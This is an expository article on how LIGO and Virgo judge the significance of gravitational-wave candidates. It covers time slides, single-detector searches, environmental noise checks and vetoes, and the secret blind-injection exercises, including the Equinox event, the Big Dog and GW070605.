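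GW150914 had a ranking of 23.6, and no slid pair reached that. The search had three categories, so the false-alarm rate was less than three in 608,000 years, or one in 203,000 years. Over 16 days, the false-alarm probability was less than 2 × 10⁻⁷. Physicists often express such a probability in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which a normally distributed quantity would have to exceed its mean to be equally unlikely. GW150914 was significant at more than 5.1 sigma, above the five sigma that particle physicists usually require for a discovery.

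The significance of 5.1 sigma was a lower limit, set by the amount of data. GW150914 produced the strongest trigger at both Hanford and Livingston, so no accidental pairing could have been as strong as the two together. The method would have given the same 5.1 sigma for a signal twice as strong.

The other pipeline, GstLAL, does not use slides. Cannon, Hanna and Keppel had already proposed one way to avoid them in *A method to estimate the significance of coincident gravitational-wave observations* (2012). GstLAL measures separately how often each detector produces triggers of a given strength and quality of fit, then multiplies the two detectors' probabilities. This gave GW150914 a false-alarm probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. But the figure assumes that noise is equally likely to set off any of the roughly 1,000 similar templates in a group. Without that assumption, the method could not have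 given a probability below about 10⁻⁸. The collaborations chose to quote PyCBC's weaker bound.

The PyCBC team set up the search on data taken before 12 September 2015, when the period they analysed began, to rule out the kind of tuning that Weber's critics had suspected. The team froze all the settings when the faster searches flagged GW150914 on 14 September.

The next strongest candidate, on 12 October 2015, had a combined SNR of only 9.6. With GW150914 removed from the time slides, PyCBC estimated this candidate's false-alarm rate at 1 in 2.3 years and its false-alarm probability at 0.02, both too high for a confident claim. Removing stronger events in this way is now standard, according to *Detecting Gravitational Waves With Disparate Detector Responses* (2019).

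### The limits of time slides

The 608,000 years of noise are really 16 days of noise, recombined. Every slide reuses the same triggers, so beyond a certain point, additional slides add almost no information. Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009), in *On the background estimation by time slides*, worked out where that point lies. With R slides, their result for the fractional error in the false-alarm rate is approximately

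error = √( 1/(Rn) + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ )

Here n is the expected number of accidental coincidences in the real run, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of triggers in the two detectors. Only the first term shrinks as R grows.

Their example is a run of about four months with a false-alarm rate of one every three years, so n is 0.1. If each detector has about 4,500 triggers, the error is about 30% with 100 slides and levels off at 2% after about 20,000. If one detector has only one trigger, the error never falls below 100%, and making more than about ten slides adds little. Capano and colleagues likewise found that precision depends on the number of loud triggers in each detector, not on the much larger number of pairs those triggers can form.

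The estimated rate of 1 in 40,000 years for the 2010 candidate was very rough. All five pairs used to calculate it contained the same Hanford trigger, so the uncertainty was about as large as the rate itself.

Slides also can't reveal a type of glitch that didn't occur during the run. One of the experiments by Capano and colleagues included loud triggers so rare that fewer than one run in ten would contain any. The estimated probabilities for the rarest candidates in that experiment varied by about four orders of magnitude. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 203,000 years therefore depends on the 16 days being typical, and nobody has watched the detectors long enough to check that.

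A more basic limitation is that sliding the data separates the two recordings of any disturbance that reached both detectors together, just as it does for a real wave. The slides would not show the coincidence, so it would look extremely significant. Abbott and colleagues state that their method assumes the noise at the two sites is uncorrelated, so physicists need other evidence that it is.

### Candidates in a single detector

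Time slides require at least two detectors, so they don't work when only one is running. For a long time, analysts didn't search single-detector data for mergers unless a telescope or particle detector had also seen something. This wasted a lot of data. In *A Search for Gravitational Waves from Binary Mergers with a Single Observatory*, Nitz, Dent and colleagues (2020) count 115 days in the first two observing runs when one LIGO detector was operating alone, compared with 173 days when at least two detectors were running.

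Even when several detectors are running, a search may identify a real signal in only one. *The GstLAL Search Analysis Methods for Compact Binary Mergers* (2019) reports that GstLAL first identified GW170817, a merger of two neutron stars, as a Hanford-only event because Livingston had a glitch at the same time.

With one detector, analysts can directly measure only whether noise has produced something as strong during the time observed. To claim a rate lower than one per observing period, they have to extrapolate. PyCBC Live, the version of PyCBC that searches data as they arrive, used a fixed threshold for single-detector candidates in the O2 run. For O3, its developers fitted a curve to how triggers become rarer with increasing ranking, and extended it to the candidate's ranking. They also excluded the shorter templates, which glitches match more easily. *Realtime search for compact binary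 mergers* (2020) warns that the extrapolated rate may be wrong if the noise changes unexpectedly.

GstLAL also extrapolates, using a smoothed version of the distribution of noise triggers. For GW190425, another probable merger of neutron stars, this gave a false-alarm rate of 1 in 69,000 years. Nitz and colleagues object that there is no evidence that the noise keeps falling off along the same curve, since a new type of glitch might appear only once in a whole run. They made a much more cautious estimate. Noise that strong had not occurred before, so they assumed it might occur about once in the total observing time. From the known merger rate, they expected about two real signals that strong in the same time. That gives a probability of 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.7, that the event was real. Virgo's data fitted a signal about half as well as they fitted noise, which lowered the probability to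 about 0.5. The detailed checks on GW190425 supported a real signal, but their effect is hard to quantify.

*Observing Gravitational Waves with a Single Detector* (2017) introduced the idea of using the known merger rate to judge whether a merger or noise is the more likely cause of an event, rather than how often noise would produce such an event. The answer still depends heavily on assumptions about rare noise. Nitz and colleagues tested several assumptions on a possible black-hole merger from 17 August 2017, which had stood out only at Livingston. Their own noise model gave a probability of about 0.4 that it was real. The 2017 model gave 0.6 or 0.8, depending on how many loud noise events they allowed for, and one GstLAL-style extrapolation gave about 0.9.

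Analysts can also look for a weaker trace of the signal in data from any other detectors that were running. *Detecting Gravitational Waves With Disparate Detector Responses* starts from loud triggers at Livingston and calculates how often noise in the other detectors would, by chance, match them as well as the real data did. For the best candidate, this was 1.5% of the time. Multiplying that by the rate of equally loud Livingston triggers gives a false-alarm rate.

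Without a second detector, analysts have to rely on the shape of the signal. The strongest new candidate that Nitz and colleagues found occurred in January 2016, while Livingston was observing alone. When they subtracted the best-fitting merger waveform, the remaining data showed excess power below 80 Hz that the subtraction had introduced. They concluded that the candidate was not a merger.

They also calculated how convincing the known detections would have been if only one detector had recorded them. GW150914 would have had a probability of 0.86 of being real on the Hanford data alone, and 0.82 on the Livingston data alone. With data from both detectors, the probability was above 0.99.

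## Could a disturbance on Earth imitate a signal?

Time slides can't reveal a disturbance that reaches both detectors together, such as the radio waves from a huge lightning strike. To rule one out, physicists record disturbances around each detector and measure how strongly these affect the strain output. They can then work out whether any disturbance recorded around the time of a candidate was strong enough to have caused it.

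### Sensors around the detector

*Environmental Noise in Advanced LIGO Detectors* (Nguyen, Schofield and colleagues, 2021) describes LIGO's environmental sensors. In the O3 run, Hanford had 62 accelerometers for fast vibrations, 14 microphones and 9 magnetometers, and Livingston had almost the same numbers. Both sites also had seismometers for slow ground motion, radio receivers and monitors of the mains voltage. Hanford has a cosmic-ray detector under one of its test masses.

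The staff don't need a separate sensor for every kind of event, because outside disturbances can reach the mirrors and the light in only a few ways. Wind, for example, shakes the ground and the air, so the seismometers, accelerometers and microphones all pick it up. Importantly, the sensors respond to a disturbance much more strongly than the interferometer does. They provide some of the auxiliary channels, the recordings other than the strain output. Many other channels track the detector itself, such as the angles of its mirrors.

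The path from a disturbance to the strain output can be hard to guess. At Hanford, ravens pecked at ice on a vent pipe outside a building. The vibrations travelled along the pipe to a pump, then through the beam tube to a metal structure inside the vacuum. Grooves in the metal reflected a little stray laser light back to a test mass. As the structure shook, this light interfered with the main beam and caused glitches. The glitches stopped after staff shielded the structure.

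### Disturbing the site on purpose

Staff create their own disturbances to measure how much gets through. They play noise through loudspeakers, shake the floor and the vacuum chambers with machines, and run alternating current through coils of wire. In initial LIGO, they placed a one-metre coil 10 to 20 metres from the magnetometer and the vulnerable parts so that both would be exposed to the same field (*Environmental Influences on the LIGO Gravitational Wave Detectors*, 2014).

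Let X be the strength of the noise in a sensor at some frequency, and Y the strength of the noise in the detector's output. Staff measure both during an injection and during a quiet period, and calculate the coupling:

coupling = √[ (Y²injection − Y²quiet) / (X²injection − X²quiet) ]

Researchers subtract squared amplitudes because the squared amplitudes of independent noises add. Multiplying a later sensor reading by the coupling predicts how much the disturbance will affect the detector's output. If the injected disturbance has no visible effect on the output, the calculation gives an upper limit on the coupling instead.

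A sensor is rarely at the exact spot where a disturbance enters the detector, so the measured coupling depends on where the source is. Moving the source changes the coupling by a factor of about 1.4 for vibrations and 1.7 for magnetic fields. Nguyen and colleagues also used the couplings to predict the effects of unplanned disturbances. Their predictions were correct to within a factor of two for loud thunder at Livingston and for most helicopter flights over the two sites.

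The formula also assumes that noise doesn't change frequency on its way to the detector's output, which wasn't always true. In Advanced LIGO's early days, vibrations near 1,000 Hz could produce noise around 100 Hz, so a motor with squealing bearings might in principle have imitated the rising tone of a merger. Physicists had to check for this separately when they examined the first detections.

Couplings change when staff replace cables or electronics, so LIGO began weekly magnetic injections. Virgo's staff automated repeated magnetic and acoustic injections during O4, according to *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* (2026).

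### What could have produced GW150914?

In an internal instrument report on GW150914, LIGO (2015) calculated how strong a disturbance would have had to be to produce the signal. The signal was equivalent to one test mass moving by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m at 100 Hz. At that frequency, a magnetic field moved the mass by about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ m per tesla, so the field would have needed a strength of

4 × 10⁻¹⁸ / 4 × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻⁷ tesla.

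This is only about 1/500 of the Earth's steady magnetic field, but a magnetometer would have recorded it as a swing of 16,000 digital counts in each direction, and no magnetometer recorded such a swing.

Vibration was a more serious possibility. Ordinary vibration at the sites produced noise only three to five times weaker than the total strain noise in the signal's frequency band. A vibration would therefore have had to be 30 to 50 times the ordinary level to produce an event with an SNR of about 10. The vibration sensors can measure the ordinary level, so they would have recorded such a vibration with an SNR of 30 to 50, but they recorded none.

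The environmental sensors did record weaker disturbances. Schofield, Roma and colleagues (2015), in *PEM vetting report for Sept. 14 candidate*, checked every sensor that registered something within half a second of the event. The disturbance that came closest to being strong enough was in a Livingston accelerometer, with an SNR of 5.7. It would have needed an SNR of more than 96 to account for the signal, so it was at least 17 times too weak. A Hanford seismometer reached 15.5 but would have needed more than 480. The likely source was an air compressor, which also appears in Lundgren's slides, *Instrumental Validation of GW150914*. These margins are much larger than the factor-of-two errors in the couplings. None of the disturbances followed the signal's rising frequency either.

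About 15% of the environmental monitoring channels at Hanford and 13% at Livingston were broken or not yet installed, including every mains-voltage monitor at Livingston. Schofield and colleagues checked each missing channel and concluded that other sensors covered for it. For example, a voltage glitch also produces a magnetic field that other sensors can detect. They also found that the software scanning the sensors had omitted some channels and searched the wrong frequencies in others. They corrected the settings and ran it again, with the same result. The scan couldn't cover the highest frequencies, so they inspected those recordings directly.

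Some disturbances could have reached both sites at nearly the speed of light. A very strong lightning strike, of 504,000 amperes, hit Burkina Faso at about the time of the event. Physicists looked at similar strikes and found no effect on the strain data. Radio signals from distant lightning also usually fall in frequency, while the frequency of GW150914 rose. Cosmic-ray showers are a few kilometres wide, far too narrow to hit both sites. A fault in electronics synchronised by GPS should have appeared at both sites at the same time, not 6.9 milliseconds apart.

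Physicists couldn't directly check one control signal, which concerns the difference between the distances from the beam splitter to the nearest mirror in each arm. LIGO calls this difference MICH. A change in MICH large enough to produce the event would have been too small for its sensor to detect. According to the instrument report, however, the control system responds too slowly to have caused the event. It works mainly below 10 Hz, and by 100 Hz its gain has fallen to about 1/100 and is dropping steeply. A malfunction therefore seems unable to produce a signal between 100 and a few hundred hertz.

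This argument relies on the system's design, so it is weaker than a direct measurement. But a fault in one detector's control system would have had to coincide with a matching signal at the other site, and time slides estimate how often such coincidences happen by chance. The evidence against an environmental cause for GW150914 is strong, though it doesn't exclude deliberate tampering, which might have bypassed the sensors.

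### Vetoes and their safety

When an auxiliary channel reveals a problem, analysts can apply a veto, a rule that removes the affected data or candidates. They sort vetoes by how serious the problem is:

- Category 1 means that the detector wasn't working properly, so the searches don't use the data. In O4 this included times when a detector was wrongly marked as ready to observe.
- Category 2 means that a known source of noise was active. Analysts usually search the data first, because the programs need long unbroken stretches, and then discard candidates from the bad times. Some of these data may still be usable at other frequencies.
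- Category 3, in earlier runs, covered less certain problems. In the 2006–2007 run, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010) used it to define the cleanest data for setting upper limits, as they explain in *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts*.

Analysts can also find vetoes without knowing how the noise gets in, by looking for an auxiliary channel whose glitches coincide with glitches in the strain data more often than expected by chance. Di Credico describes the method in *Gravitational wave burst vetoes in the LIGO S2 and S3 data analyses*, which covers two runs in 2003 and early 2004. A veto's efficiency is the percentage of strain triggers it removes, and its dead time is the percentage of observing time it removes. The two would be about equal for a useless veto. The veto proposed for the second run had an efficiency of 12% and a dead time of less than 0.5%, so it removed at least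 24 times as many triggers as expected by chance.

Even a channel with high efficiency may be unsafe to use as a veto, because it might also respond to gravitational waves. A strong wave would then trigger its own rejection. Analysts test for this with hardware injections, and a channel that responds to them isn't safe. One Livingston channel failed because it measured the same output light as the strain channel, in a different phase, and contained a little of the injected signal. Some channels are safe only above a threshold. Di Credico's veto used a high threshold because weaker triggers in the channel had coincided with a few injections.

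Vetoes now remove little data. In the first part of O4, which lasted about eight months, they removed 1.66 days of observing time at Hanford and 3.36 days at Livingston, according to *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts*.

### Rejecting a candidate after seeing it

*Upper limits on gravitational wave bursts in LIGO's second science run* reports a search of about ten days of data from early 2003. Analysts had looked for useful vetoes in advance and found none. The best option would have removed about 15% of the triggers, but also 5% of the data. Of the 16 coincidences the search found, 15 failed a test of whether the waveforms matched, and one passed every test the analysts had set.

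Analysts then examined the auxiliary channels and traced the signal in the two detectors Hanford had at the time to the sound of an aircraft. The signal became known as the "airplane event". Before the next run, staff reduced the effect of sound on the detectors by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Analysts also began rejecting data when the microphones recorded too much noise, which removed less than 1% of the observing time.

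The microphone recordings were a good reason to reject the airplane event. But an analyst who searches enough channels for a reason to dismiss a candidate will often find one. GW170817 lasted about 75 seconds and, besides the glitch at Livingston, overlapped with many environmental disturbances. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that some could have contributed noise with an SNR of up to 4. None could have produced the whole signal, and none matched its shape, but a rule that rejected any candidate near a disturbance might have rejected GW170817. Late vetoes can also bias a search that finds nothing, because removing its only surviving event makes the upper limit on the rate of real events look tighter.

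One protection is to tune the selection cuts before looking at the real coincidences, as Abadie and colleagues did using simulations and time-shifted data. Another is to apply a new rule to the whole run. In *LIGO/Virgo G270580*, a notice to astronomers, Hughey (2017) withdrew a candidate because snow ploughs had been working near Hanford. Analysts flagged several hours of snow clearing over the winter, including the data that contained the candidate. LIGO has published a list of the vetoes from its second advanced run, with their definitions and the amount of data each removed.

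Measured couplings reduce the need for judgement. In O3, software multiplied each disturbance near a candidate by the relevant coupling and flagged the candidate for human review if the predicted effect exceeded a tenth of the detector's background noise. In the first half of the run, nobody withdrew a candidate because of this check alone. People still had to help vet all 39 published events.

Some candidates are rejected late because of problems with the detector. In November 2019, a candidate called S191110af had a false-alarm rate of one in 12 years, as Live Science reported in *Mysterious Gravitational Wave Sparks Days-Long Hunt*. Four days later, Chatterjee (2019) announced in *LIGO/Virgo S191110af* that Hanford had been producing an unusual number of glitches at the same frequencies as the candidate. A false-alarm rate based on typical noise can be badly wrong when the detector is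 briefly noisier than usual.

### Why not veto more?

Every veto risks removing a real signal. Analysts in an earlier LIGO–Virgo study tested a veto for passing aircraft and found it safe because it rejected no more hardware injections than chance would predict. It still rejected some, because planes happened to be overhead during those injections. *Identification of long-duration noise transients in LIGO and Virgo* (2011) proposes separating aircraft noise from signals by frequency to keep more of the data. A veto also removed a simulated merger that colleagues had secretly planted in 2007.

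Vetoes also remove noise triggers, which the pipelines use to estimate how often glitches occur and how strong they can be. If analysts remove most examples of a certain glitch but miss one, the pipeline may have too few left to identify it as noise, and may rate it as more significant than it is. This is a reason to prefer narrow vetoes, but vetoes are still useful. For the second-strongest candidate of autumn 2015, they lowered the estimated false-alarm probability from 14% to 2% by removing unrelated noise.

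Analysts can often remove a loud glitch and keep the rest of the data through gating, which smoothly reduces the data to zero around the glitch. In *Upper Limits on the Isotropic Gravitational-Wave Background* (2025), gating removed only 0.093% of the analysed Hanford data and 0.068% of the Livingston data.

### Sorting glitches by machine

Glitches remain common even though the detectors have improved. *Analysis of LIGO glitches* (2025) reports that Livingston had about 31 per hour with an SNR above 10 in the first part of O4, compared with 26 in O3. Staff had reduced glitches from scattered light between 18 and 30 Hz, but glitches at lower frequencies increased. *GSpyNetTreeS* (2025) puts the chance that a glitch overlaps a merger signal at roughly 10%, based on O3. An expert marks the affected times and frequencies by hand before analysts subtract the glitch. The paper presents a prototype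 that marks them automatically, using an image-recognition method that draws boxes around objects in photographs.

Other programs sort glitches into families by their shape, which helps staff look for a common cause. A classifier trained on one detector may do poorly on another, so *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) describes one built for Virgo. Classifiers can also become outdated when a detector upgrade changes its glitches. *The Sound of Noise* (2026) tries to reduce the need for new labelled examples by starting with a model trained on ordinary audio recordings.

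These programs work mainly from the strain data, so they can recognize a familiar glitch without identifying its cause. An unfamiliar shape could be a new kind of glitch or a new kind of astronomical signal. Auxiliary channels can help tell them apart, and LIGO has released some publicly. *An Unsupervised Search for Novel Instrumental Glitches in LIGO O4a* (2026) uses them to check unusual events. Staff still investigate noise at the instruments, as *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts* (2026) describes for the rest of O4.

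Some glitches leave no trace in any auxiliary channel. By the time physicists examined GW150914, they had found no such trace of "blips", short bursts that can resemble the merger of a neutron star with a black hole. No veto could remove blips, so the searches had to rely on the shape of the signal and on the second detector.

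## What happened when false signals were planted in secret?

Sensors and time slides provide evidence about a candidate, but people have to decide whether it is strong enough to announce a discovery. By 2007 other physicists had not accepted any announced detection of gravitational waves, so LIGO and Virgo had no successful example to follow and rehearsed the decision instead. In 2007 and again in 2010, a few members secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a wave, then left their colleagues to find the signal, judge it and decide whether to publish.

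### The rules

According to LIGO's account of the 2010 exercise, the analysts agreed in advance that a few chosen members could inject zero, one or more signals without telling anyone. The injectors put a record of what they had done in an envelope, to stay closed until the searches were complete. Until then, everyone had to treat any candidate as real.

The injection team had about five members, chosen because they knew how to carry out an injection, according to Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO physicists who had to analyse the 2010 signal. They write in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that many senior managers did not know the secret. In 2007, only one or two people may have known, according to Physics World's *the ghost in the machine*.

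A blind injection was physically the same as any other hardware injection. In the initial detectors, current in coils pushed on small magnets attached to the mirrors. Staff normally flag the time of each injection in the data so that searches can ignore it, but the blind injectors left out the flag. Their signals still left a trace in the channels that recorded what was sent to the coils, and the other members promised not to look at those channels.

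Because the injectors might have planted no signals, a convincing candidate could be the discovery the analysts were looking for. Few people expected the detectors of the time to be sensitive enough to find a real wave. If the analysts had known that there was exactly one injection, they would have assumed that the first convincing candidate was the fake and had little reason to work hard on it.

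### What secrecy adds

Staff made thousands of open injections and only a small number of blind ones, according to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014). Blind injections test steps that analysts and committees don't have to take when they already know a signal is there: deciding how rare a candidate must be to be taken seriously, going through a checklist, and asking hundreds of colleagues to put their names to a claim. Kanner and Weinstein add that a group should settle its standards before a discovery, because emotions run high and reputations are at stake when one seems close.

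They also believe that knowing the signal might be fake reduced bias. Some colleagues wanted to "kill" the candidate and looked only for faults, while others wanted to "elevate" it and looked only for support. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, calls this the genius of the scheme, because it gave everyone a reason to doubt what they already believed. Enthusiasts had to consider that the signal might be false, and sceptics had to consider that the detectors might be good enough after all.

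The argument seems stronger for enthusiasts than for sceptics. Sceptics who thought the detectors too weak to find a real wave could dismiss a convincing candidate as an injection without changing their minds. Weinstein's own slides include the temptation to assume that an event is probably a blind injection, reject it and get some sleep.

### The Equinox event

The first exercise began on 29 August 2007, when the injectors tested their method by trying to inject three short bursts, five minutes apart. An error in the second burst disturbed the Livingston detector so much that it stopped working as an interferometer, according to *S5 Burst Hardware Injections*, a record kept by the Gravitational Wave Open Science Center, which publishes the detectors' data.

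The real exercise took place on 22 September, near the autumn equinox. The injectors sent a burst of about 12 milliseconds into all three LIGO detectors, two of which were then at Hanford. A fast search detected it the same day. *Follow up of the Equinox Event* (Blackburn, 2008) gives SNRs of 11.8 and 5.4 for the two Hanford detectors and 11.3 for Livingston. The second Hanford detector had arms half as long and was about half as sensitive, so a real wave should have produced an SNR about half as large there.

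The analysts used three search programs that assumed no particular waveform. They set their selection rules in advance so that each search would let through about 0.05 false events or fewer. In August 2008, they looked at the results of the program most sensitive to this kind of signal. The Equinox event was the only one above its threshold. A second program also registered the event, but below its threshold. The third didn't search frequencies that low.

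Blackburn presented the case to the collaborations in Amsterdam a year and a day after the event, under the subtitle "Can we claim a detection?" He had several points in its favour:

- The signals in the different detectors agreed unusually well.
- The event hadn't happened in one of the noisy parts of the run.
- A long checklist had turned up no instrumental cause.

But the event was a short, low-frequency burst, like most of the glitches in the background. The main Hanford detector had also produced weak triggers at about three times its usual rate around that time. And the signal's frequency seemed to fall after its peak, whereas a merger's frequency should rise.

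The numbers did not settle the matter. In time slides equivalent to roughly 500 years, the analysts found 19 accidental events at least as strong, or one every 26 years. Removing times covered by the less certain vetoes left ten, or one every 43 years. The search that found the event covered about half a year, so its chance of producing such an event from noise was only about 1%. However, the analysts had also searched other frequency ranges and combinations of detectors, using several programs. They estimated that all these searches together were equivalent to 5.1 years of observing. The chance of at least one accidental event that rare was therefore

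1 − exp(−5.1/43) ≈ 0.11.

Blackburn also mentioned a preliminary rate of one in 300 years, which came from a search he called very restrictive. It covered a single month and used a single template at 100 Hz, very close to the event's frequency. If the analysts had relied on this search, they would have invited the criticism Weber faced, that he had fitted his method to the result he wanted.

Blackburn concluded that the event was very interesting but not beyond reasonable doubt. The collaborations agreed, and neither claimed a detection nor ruled one out. Collins (2011), who watched the physicists throughout, reports in *Gravity's Ghost* that they argued for 18 months about what to say. They knew all along that the signal might be fake, and they learned that it was when they opened the envelope.

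The analysts did not necessarily make the wrong decision when they failed to claim a signal that was in the data. Suppose that before the run, they had put the chance of detecting a real burst that strong at 1%. Noise had an 11% chance of producing a signal that strong, so it would have been about eleven times as likely an explanation. A collaboration that announced such candidates would soon have announced a false one. The exercise also showed that, under such a demanding standard, the analysts would have failed to claim a real wave of the same strength and shape.

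### A planted merger behind a veto

The injectors also planted a signal in the 2007 data that imitated two objects of 1.1 and 5.1 solar masses spiralling together and merging. This test went wrong in a different way. Waves from earthquakes near Sumatra shook the ground at Livingston for 30 to 40 minutes, and the signal arrived during that time. A category 3 veto, which analysts used for less certain problems, covered the whole disturbance and removed the signal from the main list of candidates.

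After completing the main list, the analysts had planned to look through the times that only category 3 vetoes had removed, in case an exceptional candidate was there. But somebody revealed the details of the injections between the two steps, so the analysts already knew what the planted merger was when they came to examine it.

The analysts carried out the checks anyway. All three LIGO detectors had registered the signal, and the templates that matched it had masses close to the true ones. It was stronger than any accidental event in the time slides, so the analysts could say only that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 14 years, the rate of the strongest accidental event. Livingston's triggers took part in more accidental coincidences than usual during the earthquake, but those involved only two detectors, were weaker, and had a different shape in the strain data. Virgo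 had not registered the signal, but it was much less sensitive, so this was not evidence against the signal.

The analysts concluded that they would probably have dismissed the earthquake as a cause and pursued the candidate. This may be true, but they made that judgment after they knew the answer, and blind injections are partly meant to avoid relying on hindsight. The episode did show that a veto for ground motion far below the signal's frequencies could have hidden a real merger, and that finding it would have depended on analysts remembering to do the second search properly.

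### Big Dog

The collaborations tried again in their next run, which ended in October 2010. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists six times when the injectors planted false merger signals or tested their ability to do so. Only the last, on 16 September 2010, imitated a merger consistently across the whole network.

Kanner, then a graduate student, had helped write the software that searched the data as they arrived. He was on call that night, and his phone woke him at 2:40 a.m. The plots showed a loud "chirp", the rising tone of two objects spiralling together, which he knew only from simulations. Nine people in the United States and Italy joined a conference call. After about half an hour, they decided the signal looked valid and sent its estimated position to astronomers.

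The position was in the constellation Canis Major, so the event became known as the Big Dog. Four groups of robotic telescopes (ROTSE, TAROT, SkyMapper and Zadko) and the Swift satellite took pictures, but they could cover only a small part of the possible area. Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!* puts that area at more than 160 square degrees, about 800 times the area of the full Moon. After eliminating variable stars, asteroids and distant supernovae from the images, astronomers found no light they could connect with the signal.

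Meanwhile, the analysts studied the signal, which had an SNR of 15 at Hanford and 10 at Livingston. Virgo was about four times less sensitive and, as expected, produced no trigger, although a later analysis of all the data together found a weak signal there. The first estimate of the chance of an accident was much less than 1%. After months of work with time slides, the analysts put the rate of such accidents at one in 7,000 years.

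A very loud glitch had occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the merger. Abadie and colleagues explain that it belonged to a familiar family of glitches, each about 10 milliseconds long, that occurred there 10 to 30 times a day. The signal took less than four seconds to rise from 40 Hz to the merger, so the two didn't overlap. When the analysts removed the glitch and ran the search again, they still found the signal. The environmental sensors had recorded a quiet night at both sites, and nobody could think of an instrumental cause, other than a blind injection, for matching chirps thousands of kilometres apart.

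Writing the paper was harder. The collaborations had about 700 members, and they argued over every word of the title. Some wanted to claim a "detection", and others only "evidence". Some thought they shouldn't publish until they had found a second event. Others asked whether they could call it the first detection, since Hulse and Taylor had already won a Nobel Prize for their pulsar. The members settled on "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black Hole Binary Coalescence", which Kanner and Weinstein say sounds like a compromise.

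The collaborations also drafted a paper on the source's properties and another on the search, and prepared the data for release. A separate detection committee checked everything. On 14 March 2011, about 300 members met in Arcadia, California, and about 100 more joined by video. They voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce. After they had opened the champagne, Jay Marx, director of the LIGO Laboratory, opened the envelope and told them that the Big Dog was a blind injection.

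### The answer was wrong too

The paper described two black holes, but the envelope also showed that the injectors had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky.

Within hours, the collaborations traced the mismatch to the injection software, an old version with two errors. One was an outdated waveform model, which made the source look like two black holes. The other was a wrong sign, which turned the signal upside down in one detector and so moved the source's apparent position. After allowing for both errors, the analysts recovered the intended values easily.

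The analysts' original estimate of the chirp mass, which Fairhurst gives as 4.4 to 5.2 solar masses, included the injected value of 4.95. But many pairs of masses give the same chirp mass, and the analysts also concluded that the heavier object was at most four times as massive as the lighter one. A neutron star of 2 solar masses would need a partner of about 20 solar masses to give a chirp mass of 4.95, a ratio of ten. The analysts had therefore excluded the kind of source that the injectors intended, because they compared the data with a different model from the one that had produced the signal.

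Abadie and colleagues judge the original analysis more favorably. They report that the estimates varied a lot between waveform models, but that a range covering all the estimates also contained most of the injected values, including the position. The analysts had also correctly found that at least one object was spinning fast, around an axis tilted relative to the orbit. The disagreement between models was a useful warning, though the paper's title did not reflect it.

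The errors show a general weakness of tests with planted signals, which is that people can make mistakes when they write the answer key. Here the mistakes did not prevent the detection, and the injectors could find them because they still had the software. But if the collaborations had trusted the envelope's contents without checking, they might have spent months looking for faults in analysis programs that had described the injected signal fairly well.

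Hundreds of people vetted the signal for six months, and none of them noticed that it had mistakenly been planted upside down in one detector. They probably couldn't have noticed, because with only two strong signals and a faint one at Virgo, some other position in the sky could account for the inverted wave.

### An injection that nobody had recorded

The most recent case came to light only this year. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran GstLAL, one of the two pipelines that had found GW150914 by matched filtering, on LIGO's public data from 2005 to 2010 to measure how much search programs had improved. The original searches covered the 487 days when at least two detectors were working, while GstLAL covered 914 days by including single-detector data.

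The top candidate on the new list was an apparent merger of two neutron stars, of 1.82 and 1.24 solar masses, on 5 June 2007. Only Livingston had registered it, with an SNR of 13.8, because the main Hanford detector was off. GstLAL estimated its false-alarm rate at 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, or about one false alarm in 1.2 billion years. If it had been real, it would have been the first gravitational wave recorded, eight years before GW150914.

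A plot of the data showed an odd spike of noise at almost exactly the moment of the merger. Fong and colleagues wondered whether somebody had injected a waveform and cut it off too early, since the abrupt end would have jolted the mirror. Neither the public lists nor LIGO's internal records included an injection within four hours of the event, so the team obtained the unpublished recordings of the signals sent to the coils at the ends of Livingston's arms. One recording contained a chirp that matched the event.

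Injectors at the time used the coils on one arm for open injections and the coils on the other for blind ones. The chirp was in the second set, so the injection is inferred to have been blind. It may have been a rehearsal, because it reached only one detector, had a faulty waveform, and came almost three months before the tests in August. It stayed in the data unmarked for almost 19 years, but GWOSC has now added it to its list.

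GstLAL's calculation was correct in that noise had not produced the event. Fong and colleagues point out that an analyst who rejected the event after seeing a glitch and no visible chirp in the plot would have been wrong, because a merger waveform was present. But only the coil recordings could distinguish a gravitational wave from a planted signal, since both can have a tiny false-alarm rate.

The next two events on the list have false-alarm rates of about one per 45,000 years and one per 15,000 years. Each appeared in only one detector and has a glitch in its plot. The coil recordings show no injection at either time, and Fong and colleagues draw no conclusion about what the events are. They may illustrate how uncertain false-alarm rates are for single detectors.

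GstLAL was also used to reanalyze the Big Dog. With data from both LIGO detectors, it gave a false-alarm rate of 2.7 × 10⁻²³ per year, compared with the original estimate of one in 7,000 years. Most of the difference probably comes from the methods, since the original estimate relied on time slides that included the candidate's own Hanford trigger.

| Case | What the injectors planted | Estimated rate from noise | What the analysts did | What went wrong |
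|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox event, September 2007 | A 12-millisecond burst in three LIGO detectors | 1 in 43 years; about a 10% chance across all searches | Investigated it for 18 months and did not claim it | The signal resembled common glitches |
| Planted inspiral, 2007 | A merger of 1.1 and 5.1 solar masses in three LIGO detectors | Below 1 in 14 years | Vetoed it, then examined it knowing the answer | Somebody revealed the injection too early |
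| Big Dog, September 2010 | A neutron star merging with a black hole, in LIGO and Virgo | 1 in 7,000 years | Voted unanimously to publish | Outdated waveform and a sign error |
| GW070605, June 2007 | An apparent neutron-star merger, at Livingston only | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, calculated in 2026 | Did not search the data at the time | Waveform cut short; no record kept |

### Was it worth the trouble?

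The changes that followed the exercises are the best evidence that they were useful. The Big Dog was the first realistic test of the programs that estimate a source's properties, according to *Big Dig* (2013), a post by the co-chair of the group that reviewed those estimates. Teams had been using different programs and waveform models. The review led them to build one shared library for the programs and another for the models, and checking the new code took years.

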